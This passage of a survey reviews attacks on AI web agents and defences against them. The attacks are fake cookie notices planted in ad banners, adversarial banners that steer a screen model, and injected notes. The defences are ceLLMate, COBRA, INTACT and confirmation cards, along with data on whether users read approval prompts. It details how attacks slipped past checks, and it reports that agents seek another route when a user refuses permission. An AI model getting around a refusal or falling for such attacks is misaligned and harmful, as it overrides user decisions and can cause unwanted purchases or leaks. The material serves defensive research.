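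Sites that sell advertising usually check where a banner leads, so they may reject a direct link to a malicious page. The researchers got around this by sending the agent to a harmless site with looser rules, where a second fake notice led to the malicious page. A plan that involves several sites includes a check for a cookie notice on each, so the agent already has a step that fits the second fake. The search for a notice also doesn't take into account which step the agent has reached, so it works the same way on a page the planner never intended to visit.

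The first check gives the DOM to another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and asks whether the DOM fits the reported position. In a simple banner, the DOM contains the word "Advertisement", which can expose the fake, but an advertiser that supplies its own HTML can replace that clue with markup for a cookie notice. The second check adds GPT-5, which compares the reported position and the original question with the screenshot. The researchers tested each check ten times against one type of banner and counted false alarms on 17 harmless tasks, with up to five plans per task.

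| | DOM check | Second-model check |
|---|---|---|
| Banner | Picture and link | Advertiser's own HTML |
| Attacks flagged | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| False alarms, all tasks | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| False alarms, browser tasks | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Ten attacks are too few to show which check is better, but neither was reliable, even though the researchers had written the prompts specifically to catch fake notices in banners. All but one of the false alarms were genuine cookie notices that the checker took for fakes, and the exception was a spreadsheet cell. A check that stops the agent on three out of eight ordinary browser tasks would be hard to tolerate. Using both checks also took 6.6 times as many tokens in total as running the agent unprotected.

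The second model is meant to help because an attack tuned to one model seldom works on another. That is a reasonable defence against altered pixels, which exploit the quirks of a particular model. But a fake cookie notice works by looking like a real one, so it can mislead any model that recognises cookie notices.

The second attack does alter pixels, but it still got past both checks. On a page from `drugs.com`, the user wanted the site's natural products database. The researchers had a copy of UI-TARS, the model that interpreted the screen, and used it to calculate changes to a banner at the top of the page. The altered banner made UI-TARS choose a link to a particular drug and explain that the drug counted as a natural product. Because the click landed on one of the site's own links, far from the banner, and came with a plausible reason, there was no obvious sign of an attack for the checks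 to detect.

This was a single demonstration against an open model with about 7 billion parameters. It doesn't show how often such an attack would work, or whether it would work at all on a commercial model that the attacker can't inspect.

Even so, the plan limits what a deception can achieve, because more ambitious attacks need more false answers. To steal data, for instance, an attacker needs a plan that already reads something private and then sends something out, and must supply false answers at both points.

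More specific questions from the planner can also help. Some of the cookie attacks failed because the planner happened to ask for a button, which an advertiser who can supply only a picture can't create. Foerster and colleagues suggest building such questions into future defences, but an advertiser who supplies its own HTML could get around this by adding a real button.

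## Limiting what an action can do whatever the agent believes

The fake cookie notice does no harm until the agent clicks its button and the browser sends a request to the attacker's site. Code outside the model can block that request regardless of why the agent clicked. This kind of defence is designed on the assumption that something on a page will eventually fool the agent.

### Why the limits apply to requests

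Rules about clicks are hard to write because the same click can have very different effects. As Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ceLLMate*, allowing a click at position (246, 1023) makes no sense, because what is there depends on the site, its current state and the screen size. Blocking one route to a page doesn't work well either. When the researchers stopped an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

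The HTTP request that the browser sends to a site's server is much more informative than the click that triggered it. GET requests usually fetch something, and POST requests usually change something. On GitLab, a POST request to an address ending in `/-/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds a login key to the user's account, whichever button or link led there. The Chrome extension ceLLMate checks every request before it leaves the browser.

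To do this, the extension needs to know what each request means on a given site. Meng and colleagues propose that a site's developers publish this information in an "agent sitemap". An invented extract for the kettle shop might look like this:

```
GET   /basket           view the basket
POST  /basket/items     add an item
POST  /orders           place an order
POST  /subscriptions    start a monthly delivery
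```

The developers, or a third party that users trust, also write a set of policies. Each policy allows an operation, forbids it or allows it on a condition, such as a maximum order total. ceLLMate then handles a task as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's request and works out which sites the task needs.
2. For each site, the model picks the smallest set of policies that covers the task and fills in any values, such as the £40 limit.
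3. The user reviews the selection and can change it.
4. The extension checks every request against the selected policies, which stay fixed unless the user changes them.

The model chooses the agent's permissions without any web page as input, so nothing on a page can widen them. A request that names no site, such as "purchase a coffee maker", gets no permissions.

Three leading models from 2025 picked exactly the right policies for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of site. They did worse when they also had to fill in values, getting everything right in 26 to 31 of 32 shopping tasks. The rules can also have gaps. A limit of $50 per order still allows two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also cap the number of orders.

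To test the extension, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that acted like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, for instance by deleting projects or stealing access tokens. The user's task needed permission only to read and write issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts. But every script attempted something the policies didn't allow, and the researchers acknowledge that the extension can't prevent misuse of a permitted operation.

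They also overstate their design's protection when they write that it blocks all attacks that manipulate the interface, including branch steering. If a false label leads the agent to order the wrong kettle for less than £40, the order is a permitted operation and goes through.

### COBRA: limits that depend on the branch

ceLLMate's permissions apply for the whole task. An agent that may place an order at the end can therefore place one at the beginning, while it is still closing a cookie notice. COBRA, which Zingrillo and colleagues published in October 2026, adapts ceLLMate's request checker and adds an isolated planner like the one in CaMeL-NOVA. It gives each branch of the plan its own limits:

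1. **Plan.** The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and any site descriptions the user has approved. If the program needs an important value that the user hasn't supplied, such as a delivery address, COBRA asks for it before starting.
2. **Attach limits.** Ordinary code extracts the branches. The planner then lists the hosts, operations and values that each branch permits.
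3. **Look.** As the program runs, a separate model answers its questions about the screen. Each answer must have the type that the plan expects, such as a number or a date, and the model can reply that the information isn't visible.
4. **Check the answer.** COBRA compares the answer with the branch's limits before using it.
5. **Check the request.** A proxy, which sits between the browser and the network, compares every outgoing request with the same limits. When the program leaves a branch, that branch's permissions expire.

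For the kettle plan, the limits might look like this invented example:

```
close the cookie notice    pages on shop.example; no orders
search for the kettle      GET  shop.example/search
buy the kettle             POST shop.example/basket/items   quantity = 1
                           POST shop.example/orders         address = "4 Mill Lane"
                           POST pay.example/charge          amount ≤ 40
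otherwise                  no further requests
```

Suppose a planted figure makes the screen model report the price of a £90 kettle as £38. The program takes the buying branch, because 38 is a valid number below the limit. The payment request then carries the real amount, £90, and the proxy blocks it.

This works only if a request includes the amount. As in the earlier checkout example, some requests contain only an item's identifier, so COBRA has to rely on what its screen model reads. ceLLMate partly solves this problem. In its Amazon example, the extension reads the total from a specific element on the checkout page, which the site's developers have identified in the sitemap. An advertisement in its own frame can't change that element, but a third-party script running in the shop's page could.

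### What STEER-Bench measured

Zingrillo and colleagues also built STEER-Bench, a benchmark of 101 tasks, including bank transfers, warehouse orders and drug dosages. They tested some tasks under several attacks, for a total of 199 attack runs. Ordinary agents lack some features the benchmark tests, so the comparison with them covers 74 of those runs. Attacks succeeded in 94.4% of runs against a standard agent and 89.5% against an agent with an isolated planner. None of the 199 succeeded against COBRA.

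The researchers then repeated each attack with the relevant part of COBRA switched off, and 87.6% succeeded, so it's unlikely that the attacks had failed earlier simply because they were badly designed.

The zero is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the same team built the defence and the benchmark, and they counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force at that point. A trick that stayed within the limits, such as swapping one cheap kettle for another, wouldn't count. The result shows that COBRA enforces its limits reliably, but it provides little evidence about how much harm is possible within them.

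The two high success rates may also overstate the danger to current commercial agents. The standard agent ran entirely on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, and the other two systems used that model to read the screen and GPT-5 to plan. A stronger model might have detected some of the false content. COBRA's result depends less on the choice of model, because its proxy treats the screen model as untrusted.

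On tasks without an attack, COBRA kept 97% of the isolated-planner agent's performance and blocked a legitimate action in four of 138 runs. The 97% figure doesn't include the large loss in performance from isolating the planner in the first place. On 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 184 when working normally and 140 when it filled both roles in COBRA, a drop of about 24%.

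With GPT-5 planning and UI-TARS reading the screen, COBRA completed 133 tasks, compared with 85 for UI-TARS alone. UI-TARS, the weaker model, gained more from a strong planner than it lost through isolation. Zingrillo and colleagues also merged five plans into one with more fallbacks, which raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105.

### The right host, the wrong operation

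COBRA can limit operations only if it has a sitemap, and few websites publish one. Without a sitemap, it limits only which hosts the agent can contact. Zingrillo and colleagues measured the difference on WASP, a benchmark of injection attacks against web agents. They looked at 19 attacks that sent an unauthorised request:

| Limits in force | Attacks using another domain | Attacks using the same site |
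|---|---|---|
| Hosts only | 0 of 5 succeeded | 14 of 14 succeeded |
| Hosts and operations | 0 of 5 succeeded | 0 of 14 succeeded |

In one of the same-site attacks, the user asked the agent to comment on a GitLab issue, and the planted text was meant to make the agent create a deploy key, which gives access to a project's code. Both requests go to the same host, so only the sitemap could distinguish them. Two other attacks depended on the wording of a comment the agent was allowed to post, so neither kind of limit could stop them.

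These were injections, but the same problem arises when a confused agent presses the wrong button on the right site. Host limits therefore protect well against fake sites but poorly against misleading elements.

The researchers built a tool, MESA, that crawls a site and drafts a sitemap. Its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 website tasks in OSWorld-MCP. COBRA would block any operation missing from the sitemap, so an incomplete draft can make a legitimate task fail. The site's owner is supposed to correct the draft. The user then has to approve the whole sitemap, and approve it again each time it changes. The sitemap that Meng and colleagues wrote for GitLab covers 51 operations. Reviewing a sitemap seems a lot to ask of someone shopping online, so a browser maker or an employer would probably have to do it.

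Both systems also miss some traffic. ceLLMate doesn't inspect WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates. COBRA's checks don't cover a desktop email program that sends messages without HTTP.

### INTACT: one element at a time

Iqbal's system, INTACT, also from October 2026, needs no sitemap. It limits what each element on a page can lead the agent to do:

1. As the page loads, INTACT records which party's script created or changed each element, since the browser's own record of origins misses more than half of third-party elements.
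2. It labels each element with the actions that the element supports. The agent can click a link or type in a text box, but can do neither with a paragraph.
3. A model picks the part of the page most relevant to the task. It then considers the elements in that part one at a time, and decides whether the task needs each one.
4. The harness carries out an action only if the element supports it, and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

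In the third step, the model sees the user's request, the current element and a short log of earlier actions. The log might show that the agent typed into a box two elements back in the same form, so the model can recognise the search button. The log contains no text from other elements.

Iqbal illustrates the effect with a page that compares insurance quotes. The user wants to open Insurer A's quote, but the page contains a planted note with a request for AI assistants to open Insurer B's instead. A conventional planner, which read the whole page at once, opened Insurer B's. INTACT's model read the note only when deciding what to do with the note itself, and the note had nothing to click.

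Iqbal tested this on 1,091 real web pages, inserting one attack into a copy of each and telling the model to follow injected instructions even when they conflicted with the user's task. The conventional planner followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got past the planner, and each could at most trigger a request for the user's consent.

The 12.8% average combines two kinds of attack with very different success rates. Some attacks directed the agent to an element the attacker didn't own, such as the link to Insurer B's quote, and only eight of 545 got past INTACT's planner. Of the 546 attacks that directed the agent to the attacker's own text box or button, 132 got through (24%). That rate was about 44% when the attacker's elements were in the site's own document rather than in a frame.

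In most of these 132 cases, the model chose to press the attacker's "Continue" button, which looked like the next step of a form. A confusion attack with a decoy button works the same way, because the misleading text is on the button itself. Hiding the other elements doesn't help against this attack and may make it worse, since the model can't compare the decoy with the genuine button. INTACT's remaining protection is the question it asks the user.

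It doesn't ask often. Without an attack, 979 of the 1,091 tasks would have raised no question. Of the other 112, 58 involved consent notices run by an outside company, such as cookie notices. A real notice can therefore trigger the same question as a fake one, and the user can tell them apart only if the question identifies who made the button.

Iqbal reports that isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks, meaning that a model judged the conventional plan suitable and INTACT's unsuitable. The same model wrote the plans, it gave no clear verdict on about a third of them, and nobody carried them out. It also rated 10% of INTACT's plans as inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones, so the true disruption rate could be higher.

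The design works poorly for some tasks. The model never sees two prices together, so it can't pick the cheapest kettle from a list. Planning a page also took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would cut this to 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version.

INTACT doesn't cover attacks that span several pages. It treats the site itself as trusted, so it offers no protection against a fake shop. That trust extends to whatever the site's own server delivers, which could include links in customer reviews. It also isn't designed to stop decoys that only make the task fail, for example by drawing the model to the wrong part of the page.

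### Three ways to get the kettle wrong

Suppose the user asks for a particular kettle from `shop.example`, for £40 or less, delivered to 4 Mill Lane.

The agent may be led to the wrong host, for example by clicking the fake cookie notice, which links to the attacker's site. COBRA blocks the request, with or without a sitemap, because the plan doesn't include that host. INTACT identifies the notice as a third party's and requests the user's approval. If the user agrees, or if the agent started on a copy of the shop, INTACT treats the attacker's page as an ordinary, trusted site. COBRA would still block requests to the copy.

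A false note can steer an agent to the wrong button on a permitted host. For example, a note beside a shop's genuine "Subscribe and save" button, which sets up monthly deliveries, might say that this is how to buy a single kettle. If COBRA restricts only hosts, it lets the agent subscribe. With a sitemap, it blocks the request because the plan includes an order but no subscription. If the note instead steers the agent to a different kettle, the operation is the same and only the product number changes. COBRA can catch that only if the plan already specifies the right number, which most users wouldn't know.

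With INTACT, the model decides whether to press "Subscribe and save" without seeing the note, so it has a fair chance of rejecting the button. If it presses the button anyway, nobody asks the user to confirm, because the button belongs to the shop.

An attacker plants a line at the checkout stating that the shop now delivers only to a collection point, and gives their own address for it. With a sitemap, COBRA compares the address in the order with the requested one, 4 Mill Lane, and blocks the order. With only host limits, COBRA lets the order through. INTACT doesn't show its model the planted line when the model fills in the address box, so the model should type the address from the user's request.

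Saved addresses are harder for both systems to handle. The order may contain only a number, such as `address_id=2`, which COBRA can't compare with a street name. If session confusion has logged the agent in to the attacker's account, address 2 could be the attacker's home. INTACT wouldn't prompt the user, because the agent would be clicking an ordinary button on the genuine shop.

### What a confirmation prompt should show

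Asking the user is supposed to catch what these limits miss, but the question has to contain facts that the attacker didn't influence. A question based only on what the agent believes repeats the agent's mistake, as with the £38 kettle earlier.

A confirmation prompt that takes its wording from the page can also mislead the user. *The Verifiable Action Card* gives the example of a "Save draft" button on a bank's page that sends 5,000 to a criminal's account. If the prompt repeats the button's label, the user agrees to save a draft and unknowingly approves the transfer.

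The paper proposes a prompt that the browser builds from the action itself:

1. Before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads where the form goes and what its fields contain, including hidden ones.
2. It compares the recipient and the amount with the user's request, and flags any that the user never mentioned.
3. The browser shows these facts in its own interface, where the page can't alter them, with "Deny" as the default.
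4. When the request leaves, the browser checks that the recipient and amount are still the ones the user approved.

The researchers tested this card in 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks. On average across the models, attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no prompt, 72% with a prompt based on the button's label, and 0% with the card. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% with no prompt.

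However, the test used a program instead of a person as the user, and the program denied every action that the card flagged. The test therefore shows that the card flagged the attacks, but not whether a person would have read it.

The card also depends on the form containing the important facts. If the kettle shop's order form holds only an item number, the card has no price to show. A dishonest site can give its fields uninformative names, although the card would still show the true destination.

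### Whether people read the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest recent test, in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent and approved or rejected its commands. At one point, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

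Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also knew they were in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Shoppers might pay more attention to a payment than programmers do to a command, but the prompt in a confusion attack is less alarming because the user did ask for a kettle.

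In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is reasonable in itself. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that commercial agents' reliance on prompts creates a high risk that users will ignore warnings or grant too many permissions.

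People seem to review plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject some plans as a matter of taste, but the difference still supports asking one substantial question before the task starts, as ceLLMate does. At that point the agent hasn't read any pages, so an attacker has had no chance to influence the question. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) explores standing rules that people without a software background can set in plain language, covering spending, sending, deleting and access to private information.

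Some questions can only be asked later, such as whether to accept a changed price. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether an action can be undone, and saving the strongest warnings for those that can't. It also observes that agents look for another way forward when a user refuses permission. If a user refuses the click on the fake cookie notice, the agent could therefore open the same site through a different link. To prevent that, the browser has to apply the refusal to the destination as well as the button.
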